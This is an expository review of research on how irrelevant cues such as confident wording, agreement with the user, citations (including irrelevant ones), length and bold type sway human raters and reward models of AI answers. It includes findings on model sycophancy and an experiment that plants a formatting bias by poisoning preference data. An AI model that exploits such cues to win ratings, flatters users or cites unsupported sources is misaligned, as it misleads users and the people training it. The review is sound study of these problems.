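Averaging can't fully explain the dilution effect, however. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that irrelevant details work by changing how well a person fits a category. Tennis and house plants don't fit the picture of a student who hardly studies, so they weaken the prediction of bad grades. Equally irrelevant details that do fit can remove the dilution or even strengthen the prediction.

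People may also give a more extreme answer without the extra facts because they overrate the good evidence when they see it alone, so a gap between the two judgements doesn't show which one is wrong. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, researchers asked people for likelihood ratios, which let them check each judgement as well as compare the two. Overrating doesn't explain the bead results, since participants already underrated two white beads and then moved further from the right answer.

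Later experiments found dilution in perception too. Hotaling and colleagues had 19 students decide which of two men a blended face resembled more. Weak evidence in one half of the face diluted strong evidence in the other half more when the halves were shifted apart than when they formed a normal face. Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, asked people whether a flickering grid had more blue or more orange pixels. Adding white pixels, which had no bearing on the question, made people less accurate and less confident. They had at most five seconds to answer, so the effect may come more from difficulty seeing the grid than from how they weighed the evidence.

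### Does it help to make people answer for their judgements?

Tetlock had found in earlier experiments that people who expect to justify their views rely less on first impressions and judge their own certainty more realistically. Before showing participants any evidence, Tetlock and Boettger therefore told half of them that they would later give a taped interview about the information they had used.

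Accountability made the dilution worse. Accountable participants' predictions were 0.62 away from the average when they saw only relevant evidence, but 0.11 away when irrelevant facts were added, so Robert's study hours hardly mattered. A second task, judging whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave the same pattern. With only relevant evidence, the accountable participants' predictions were as extreme as anyone's, so caution alone doesn't explain the result. When the extra facts pointed the same way as the study hours, their predictions were more extreme than the others' (0.78 against 0.67), because they made more use of all the information, whether or not it was useful.

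The students' written thoughts show how irrelevant details affected their judgements. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness meant he was superficial and so likely to get poor grades, while another thought his occasional sport showed he was energetic and so likely to get good ones. Each average comes from only 20 students, but the result is a reason not to assume that more careful raters will be less affected by irrelevant material.

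Tetlock and Boettger also considered whether the participants were being reasonable. People seldom mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a listener has grounds to assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports an experiment on judgements of a product and concludes that such rules of conversation explain part of the effect. They probably don't explain all of it, because Tetlock and Boettger still found dilution after telling participants that they might not find the information useful.

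### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

Other irrelevant cues push judgements in a particular direction. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance did rise. The other was overconfident, and students tended to prefer this adviser in all three experiments. They thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the experiment that tested this, confidence also affected their beliefs about how often an adviser had been right. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more.

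Trusting an adviser more for sounding confident is a mistake. Suppose two advisers make the same ten predictions, and seven turn out to be right. The first gives each prediction a 70% chance of being correct, and the second gives each one 95%. The average squared error of their probabilities is 0.21 for the first adviser and 0.27 for the second, so a client who relies on the stated probabilities does better with the first.

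Confidence is often real evidence. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* describes experiments in which pairs of people had to agree on an answer. People with strong evidence suggested an answer first almost three times as often as those with weak evidence, so speaking first had a likelihood ratio of nearly 3. But whoever spoke first also tended to persuade the other person even when the evidence was weak. Confidence was about as persuasive when people communicated by computer as when they met face to face, so it seems to come across mainly in words.

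People rely on irrelevant information most when they have little else to go on. In two experiments reported in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, participants saw other people's estimates but were not told how accurate they were. Other people's confidence most influenced the participants who were unsure of their own estimates.

A source may still influence people after they learn it is unreliable. In *Source unreliability decreases but does not cancel the impact of social information*, people became more confident in their own judgements when someone else agreed with them. Agreement from a competent person had more effect, but an incompetent person's view still had some influence. The experiment did not vary how confident the other person sounded, so it is only indirect evidence about confident speakers who turn out to be wrong.

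### Photographs that prove nothing

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and others "This famous person is dead". When students didn't know a name well, a photograph made them more likely to answer "true" to either claim. The researchers had paired photographs equally often with living and dead celebrities, so the photographs had no diagnostic value.

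The paper reports four experiments with 264 students in all. A short verbal description of the photograph worked about as well as the photograph itself, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting pictures. Photographs also made difficult trivia claims seem truer. One such claim was that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. A participant in a later pilot study accepted it because the nuts in the picture "kind of look like peaches". Newman and colleagues suggest that a related picture helps people think of such pseudo-evidence, or makes the claim easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) add that people may take a photograph as the speaker's attempt to offer evidence, much as they assume that irrelevant facts must be relevant. Zhang and colleagues say existing research can't easily separate these explanations.

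A related photograph has only a small effect on how true a claim seems. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) had 65 British students rate false claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true), and a photograph raised the average from 5.06 to 5.25. The effect disappeared in two experiments, with 301 people each, where every participant saw photographs with all of the claims or with none. A photograph apparently makes a claim more believable only when people also see claims without one. Raters see this kind of contrast when they compare a decorated AI answer with a plain one.

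Replications have had mixed results. King-Nyberg (2025), in *The photo-truthiness effect*, found the effect overall across six preregistered experiments, but some claims seemed less true with a photograph. Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, found no bias towards "true", either immediately or 48 hours later.

### Neuroscience that explains nothing

In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more convincing. One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know. A good explanation of this tendency said that people have trouble switching to another point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the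 frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier study in which 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts rated good and bad explanations, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included it. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found a mild effect among laypeople.

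Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations. But Väth and colleagues point to several studies in which length didn't account for the effect of the neuroscience. The evidence that brain images persuade people is weaker. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on a well-known finding that such images make a text more credible. When their attempts failed, they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* also reports that adding a brain image to irrelevant neuroscience text had no further effect.

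Väth and colleagues tried the curse-of-knowledge example on 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version from −2 to 2.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The students rated the good explanation 0.87 points above the bad one when neither mentioned the brain, but only 0.21 points above it when both did. The gap narrowed mainly because students rated the good explanation lower when it mentioned the brain. These are raw averages for a single example, and they varied a lot from year to year. In the team's online study of 430 people, mentioning neuroscience raised ratings mainly among less expert participants, and its effect didn't differ reliably between good and bad explanations.

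### Weakening good evidence or standing in for it

An irrelevant cue can therefore weaken good evidence, as Robert's tennis did, so that the judge distinguishes less sharply between good and bad. It can also stand in for evidence, as a photograph does for someone who has never heard of the celebrity, and move the judge towards whichever answer has the cue.

Irrelevant information may both distract people from the right conclusion and lead them to a wrong one. In a randomised experiment reported in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, a conspicuous distracting finding at the start of a case cut medical students' average accuracy from 0.27 to 0.11. Errors related to that finding rose from 0.13 to 0.33, so the students were also drawing a wrong conclusion from it.

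When developers combine many judges' votes, extra judges can make up for diluted evidence, but they make the result worse when all of them favour the same misleading cue. Suppose a judge scores the correct answer 2 points above the wrong one on the Bradley–Terry scale, and so chooses it 88% of the time. If irrelevant detail halves the gap, the judge still chooses correctly 73% of the time, and a majority of nine independent judges is right 93% of the time. If a confident tone instead adds 3 points to the wrong answer, each judge chooses correctly only 27% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 7% of the time.

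## Which cues sway human raters of AI answers?

Researchers can test whether a cue sways raters by changing the cue and seeing whether the ratings change. They can also look at past votes and check which features the winning answers tended to have. This costs less and covers far more answers, but it can't show that a feature caused the wins, because a confident or neatly formatted answer may also be better. The largest studies of human raters rely on past votes, so some of the best-known findings are only correlations.

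### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the confidence of AI answers. They had language models of the time summarise news stories, describe products and explain how to do things. In some prompts they hid an instruction to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in others an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain. Separate groups of online workers scored the 1,500 answers for overall quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive they were. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

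The workers undercounted factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers thought the cautious answers contained more.

The hidden instructions changed more than tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison. The study therefore didn't use true counterfactual pairs (two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature). Comparing the workers' error counts with the researchers' own reduces this problem, but the researchers knew what they were testing and say their labels are not strictly unbiased. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68). Confidence may have raised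 the scores, or good answers may have sounded more confident.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether people act on confident wording. Its participants, 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English. With each question they saw only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. When the opening expressed near-certainty, they relied on the AI 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

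The participants had little to go on besides the wording, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Rathi and colleagues also had three models answer exam questions and express a level of confidence in each answer. Two of the models were about equally accurate at every level of expressed confidence, so for them confident wording had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The third, GPT-4o, was only slightly more accurate when its wording was confident.

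People also tend to rely on plain statements ("The answer is…") even more than on emphatic ones. Hedging may therefore reduce trust in an answer more than emphasis increases it. The reduction varies between languages, since the same people discounted hedges more in Japanese, where hedging is normal, than in English. The experiment measured reliance on a single answer, though, and a rater comparing two complete answers has more evidence.

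*Mind the Style* (2026) reports an experiment that found no significant difference between a friendly chatbot and a direct one in how helpful people thought they were (average ratings of 6.16 and 5.98) or how much people liked them. Separate groups appear to have rated the two chatbots, whereas raters of AI answers usually compare them side by side.

### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic answer agrees with or flatters the user regardless of what is true. In 2024 Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that raters may favour such an answer because it feels supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and think the answer is right.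 The second effect should be strongest when raters judge answers to their own prompts.

Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They used three datasets of human choices. For HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, visitors voted on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators from five countries, recruited to capture differences in values.

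The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

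In many comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user equally. When one agreed more, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact.

The most worrying figure is the 23.4% for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena. It fits the self-agreement explanation, because a user who asks there who was right in a family quarrel also votes on the replies. But that explanation doesn't account for contested factual claims, where the gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF (9.8%) than in Chatbot Arena (7.8%). Some of these categories may also contain little more than 100 comparisons, in which case chance could explain some of the differences.

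As claims became more consequential, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that each project put its raters in a different role, so a dataset reflects how people were asked as well as what they like. They didn't vary the role experimentally, and the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and raters.

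Even where raters favour agreement, they may not be the main reason models are sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before training on preference data, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

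### Citations

Citations let raters check an answer, but they also make it look well supported to raters who don't check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by visitors to a public site, who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers from AI systems that search the web. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for features of the answers, and found that answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209).

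For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model read the cited pages and check whether they supported the attached claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer with one standard deviation more citations of either kind would have about a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

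The researchers didn't add or remove any citations, so this doesn't prove that irrelevant citations won votes. A thorough answer may contain more citations of every kind, including a few irrelevant ones. "Irrelevant" also covered pages on a related subject and claims that differed only subtly from the source, so even a voter who opened the link might not have noticed. Still, the result suggests that voters didn't reward citations for supporting the claims, which is worrying if developers train models on such votes.

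*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 303 online participants each typed ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the AI's short answers from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, and the number stayed the same for each participant. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. For some participants, the addresses came from other people's questions.

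In a study by Ding and colleagues, answers without citations received an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for the participants' backgrounds, valid citations added 0.39 points to an answer's rating. Answers with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones, but still 0.13 points higher than those with none. The researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13-point difference could easily be due to chance.

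The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Participants hovered over the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and anyone who didn't hover couldn't tell a random citation from a valid one. For the checked answers to account for the whole penalty, their ratings would have to fall by nearly three points, but the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. People also didn't trust later answers less after checking a random citation. Part of the penalty may be due to chance, because the analysis treated all ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are.

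*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides firmer evidence that bad citations raise trust. In a preregistered randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population, links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, significantly increased people's trust in AI search results. Trusting a single answer differs from voting between two, but this result supports a causal reading of the Search Arena finding.

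Researchers judging scientific answers seem to behave differently, tending to prefer answers with fewer citations but a wider spread of sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in past judgments by 102 researchers on 12,249 SciArena comparisons and by 31 PhD-level annotators on 169 ResearchQA comparisons.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in chance of winning, SciArena | Change in chance of winning, ResearchQA |
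|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Total citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |

Hou and colleagues measured citation diversity by entropy, which is zero if an answer cites one paper six times and 2.6 if it cites six papers once each. Their statistical model estimates the effect of the total number of citations with diversity held constant, so the negative figure describes extra citations that add no variety, such as citing the same paper again. Citing a new source also increases diversity, which counts in an answer's favor. The researchers who judged the answers may therefore have disliked repetition more than citations as such.

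That removes part of the conflict with Search Arena. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the tasks and the raters. A researcher reading a literature summary knows the field and may recognise the papers, while a member of the public asking for a recommendation often won't know the websites. SciArena and ResearchQA also gave annotators access to the cited sources, though the annotators may not have opened them. The flaw they penalised most heavily, a citation with no matching entry in the reference list, is visible without opening any source. Ding and colleagues' participants could also have checked, but rarely did.

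The type of claim also affects how much people want a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two sentences should have one. Participants chose medical sentences over every other type, between 57% and 76% of the time. They judged isolated sentences rather than AI answers, but a citation may well matter more to someone asking about a drug than to someone asking for a film recommendation.

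### Length and layout

The most detailed recent study of layout, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes between 116 models on compar:IA, the French government's chatbot comparison site. It controlled for which model wrote each answer, so that bold type would not look persuasive just because good models used it more. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when the study considered only formatting, and 11% higher odds when it also considered length and language. An 11% increase in the odds would turn a 50% chance of winning into about 53%. Length added 8% to the odds, and lists made no significant difference.

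These features usually occur together because long answers have more room for headings and bold phrases, so the separate figures are uncertain. Answers with more varied wording had 17% higher odds of winning, a larger difference than for any of these features. That difference could reflect more specific content as well as style.

Bold type added 16% to the odds when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% when they voted after several. The psychology of irrelevant cues suggests that people would rely less on layout once they have better evidence, such as how a chatbot handles follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may also differ in their tasks or their patience. In an exploratory breakdown that considered only formatting, bold type was most strongly associated with votes on requests for advice (39%) and had no clearly positive association for translations.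 This pattern would be expected if bold type helps people scan an answer, but Zilinskas and colleagues say that only a randomised test of formatting could separate such help from bias.

The results for length are less consistent. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in length changes an answer's chance of winning. For the two public sites, the figures assume that both answers would otherwise be equally likely to win.

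| Votes | Raters | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| compar:IA | French-speaking public | +2 points |
| Search Arena, all questions | International public | +8 points |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | International public | +4 points |
| SciArena | Researchers | −1 point (not significant) |
| ResearchQA | Annotators at PhD level | +21 points |

A standard deviation in length is a different number of words in each dataset, so only large differences between the rows mean much. Within Search Arena, length mattered about half as much when people wanted a single fact, which is sensible. Specialists judged both SciArena and ResearchQA, so expertise can't explain why their results differ. All the ResearchQA answers came from the same two models, and Hou and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of length from a general preference for one of them. If the better model also wrote longer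 answers, its quality would inflate the estimated effect of length.

An older study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found no discernible difference in average length between the answers human raters preferred and those they rejected. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, and were capped at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, while the median answer on compar:IA was 691 tokens. Raters therefore had little chance to show a preference for long answers.

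The cap may be only part of the explanation. On compar:IA, extra length was more strongly associated with winning among short answers (45% higher odds) than among long ones (6%), perhaps because sentences added to a short answer are more likely to contain something the user needs. All of Bansal and colleagues' answers also came from a single model, so raters could not have favored longer answers because they came from more capable models.

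The raters' backgrounds may matter too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public dataset of annotators' choices, reports that a model trained on its English data gave longer answers, and attributes this to a preference for length in those data. The results for its multilingual data suggest a weaker preference for formatting. The paper also raises the possibility that some annotators prefer answers written for beginners, in which case they would find extra explanation useful where an expert would find it tiresome.

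### Time, pay, expertise and instructions

The evidence that hurried or poorly paid raters rely more on surface cues is indirect, because these studies didn't vary raters' pay or time. Ding and colleagues paid $2 for a task that took a median of 17 minutes, or about $7 an hour. In that time participants had to write ten questions, read and rate the answers, and fill in a questionnaire, so it isn't surprising that they left nine in ten sets of citations unchecked. But higher pay doesn't guarantee caution, since Rathi and colleagues paid $16 an hour and their participants still relied on most of the confident openings. Looking up the answer would have taken effort, and their reported pay didn't depend on being right.

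Expertise probably helps most when raters can use it to check the content. Hosking and colleagues read carefully and found errors that the online workers had missed. But they were also more motivated than the workers and knew which errors to look for, so greater knowledge may not be why they found them. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may judge citations lazily, and the clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study did not base their choices on accuracy and harmlessness alone.

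Raters' judgments also depend on whether they score answers or compare them. Bansal and colleagues asked people to score individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between pairs of the same answers. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 58% of cases. That figure includes pairs that tied by one method but not the other, and the two answers tended to be close in quality when the methods disagreed. The researchers noticed that raters gave higher scores to answers packed with information but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers directly. A cue may therefore affect scores more than direct choices, or the reverse.

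Hou and colleagues say that developers who collect preferences from experts often leave the criteria vague, let the experts decide what matters, and expect the reward model to infer it from their choices. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters score 900 answers for quality by whatever standard they liked, and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and details that contradicted the user's request lowered it much less, even though four of the five sources of answers were AI models that could easily get facts wrong.

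Naming a criterion is not enough to make people judge it separately, though more precise instructions would probably help. The workers who missed errors in assertive answers had been looking specifically for factual errors. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been told to judge its facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find faults to match it.

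## How do reward models learn to reward surface features?

Most of the raters' preferences for bold type, extra length or agreement were mild, but a reward model trained on thousands of their choices can give these cues more weight than the raters did. *DynaCF* (2026) attributes this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on correlations that hold in its training data but don't match the task its developers intended.

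### Many reward functions fit the same votes

In the video game CoinRun, the character must reach a coin, which is always on the right during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a learning system can confuse "running to the right" with "getting the coin", since both goals fit everything it has seen. Preference data can have the same ambiguity. If the longer answer in every pair is also the more complete one, a reward for length and a reward for completeness predict the votes equally well. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the uncertainty about which reward is right doesn't depend on sample size, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

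Real preference data are less extreme. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier counts in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the pairs in open datasets. Suppose it wins 60 of 100 training pairs, and a reward model can see only which answer is longer. The model adds a bonus w to the longer answer, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a 1 / (1 + e^−w) chance of winning. The best fit is the bonus that makes this chance 60%:

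w = log(0.60 / 0.40) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A bonus bigger than 0.41 would fit the data worse, because it would make the longer answer's 40 losses too unlikely. The average of −log P is 0.693 with no bonus, 0.673 with a bonus of 0.41 and 0.713 with a bonus of 1. Fitting the formula therefore doesn't exaggerate the raters' preference.

Using the reward model to select answers exaggerates the raters' preference for length. Under best-of-N selection, this model would pick the longer answer in all 100 pairs, although the raters picked it in 60. A better model would do the same whenever two answers were otherwise equal. This matters for interpreting experiments on reward models, because many measure how often a model gives the higher score to the version with a cue. A rate of 90% shows that the cue raises the score consistently, but the rise may be small.

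A reward model can learn a bonus for length even if the raters never consider length. Suppose raters choose the more complete answer 80% of the time, and the longer answer is the more complete one in two thirds of the pairs. The longer answer then wins 60% of the time. A model that could identify the more complete answer every time would learn a bonus of log 4, or 1.39, for completeness and none for length. If it identifies the more complete answer in only three of four pairs, the best fit is a bonus of 0.58 for apparent completeness and 0.34 for length. Length partly substitutes for the completeness that the model fails to detect. This is useful as long as longer answers really are more complete, but an answer padded with empty sentences also gets the bonus.

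Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same two routes in *Selective Tie Learning*. A cue can predict the preferred answer directly, or it can gain some predictive power by accompanying real quality. Both routes depend on the source of the comparison pairs, so adding more pairs from that source doesn't remove the model's reliance on the cue. Their theory covers simple models with a fixed list of features. It also concerns direct preference optimisation, which fits much the same formula to the chatbot itself, without a separate reward model.

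A large neural network learns its own features, and surface features are probably easier to learn. Recognising a bulleted list takes much less computation than checking a proof. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that the neurons carrying signals of bias were mainly in the early layers of reward models. This is consistent with surface features being easier to learn, but it doesn't show that the models learned them first. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features and noisy preferences could both make a reward model more likely to rely on the wrong features.

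### Planting a preference for lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, created such biases on purpose. They deleted the examples that contained the format they were studying, either bold type or lists, from a dataset of 71,600 preference pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in the format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

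| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Model chooses bold version | Model chooses list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

In this experiment, 0.7% of the data is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect because every planted pair favours the list and no other pair contains one. In ordinary data, some raters reject the answer with the list, which limits the bonus a reward model learns to give lists. The result therefore shows how easily a bias can form around a feature that is rare in the training data. In a dataset full of lists, 500 careless votes might have much less effect.

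The model that had seen no bold type in training still chose it 57.5% of the time, which is only just outside the range expected by chance with 200 pairs. If the preference is real, it may come from the language model the researchers turned into a reward model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing models, including FsfairX, an open reward model trained on 700,000 pairs. Their figures let us compare what was in those pairs with what the model learned to reward.

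| Feature | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | FsfairX chooses the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

For all six features, the model's preference matched the direction of the difference in its training data, although those differences were never more than about four percentage points. The size of the difference did not reliably predict the strength of the preference. Bold type and lists were both about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, yet the model chose bold type far more consistently. This evidence covers only one model and six features, and better answers may simply have contained more lists. But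 if the data had no influence, all six directions would match only about once in 64 tries.

### Do reward models want what people want?

A reward model's strong preference for a feature is a fault only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human judgements of the same pairs of answers that they gave to reward models. They studied preferences for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. When the question is about the benefits of exercise, for example, a jargon-filled answer says that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", while a vague one says that it "supports health".

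To make counterfactual pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o write an ordinary answer, rewrite it to add one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other because rewriting also makes unintended changes, and a comparison with the original would mix up the effects of those changes with the effect of the feature.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, with the majority view taken as the result. Paid online raters judged four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language-processing research, so those raters knew what the study was testing. The four reward models ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public dataset, Skywork v0.2.

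Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of a given surface feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently. A good reward model should have a miscalibration of zero and the same skew as people.

People preferred the lengthened version of an answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. The human result is consistent with the public votes that favoured longer answers, because longer answers on a voting site often contain more information, whereas these rewrites mostly added words. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs and the models in 47.5%, so the models didn't favour jargon overall but penalised it much less than people did. The models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, again much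 more often than people did.

The reward models and people agreed most about structure. Both chose the structured version in roughly nine pairs out of ten, and miscalibration was only about 13%, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five features. Two judges who each chose structure 89.5% of the time, regardless of the question, would disagree in only 19% of pairs, so the low figure mostly reflects a shared preference for structure. It is weak evidence that the models can distinguish when a list is useful from when prose would be better. For jargon, miscalibration was above 50%, slightly worse than the 49% that independent choices would produce. The models' choices apparently bore no relation to which answers people thought jargon had improved.

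Averaged over the five features, the presence of a cue correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The human average is close to zero because people strongly liked structure but disliked padding and jargon. With about 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage could be off by about ten points in either direction.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. By the same calculation as for length, a model trained on that feature alone would learn a bonus of 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify slight patterns in their training data. This explanation fits the bias toward structure best. For length, vagueness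 and sycophancy, the correlations with human choices in the training sample were about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where people disliked padding. A simple imbalance in the votes therefore doesn't explain why the models scored longer answers higher. They may have learned to do so because length often accompanies quality.

### A length bias in the other direction

Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they did not need human judgements. They tested an older reward model based on the small language model DeBERTa and four newer ones that were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark.

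The test for length bias used primary-school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a long-winded rewrite of the correct solution that averaged 477 words. A sound reward model should score the rewrite above the wrong solution as often as it does the original correct solution. The table shows the results of this test and two others.

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Chooses a wrong answer that the user suggested |
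|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

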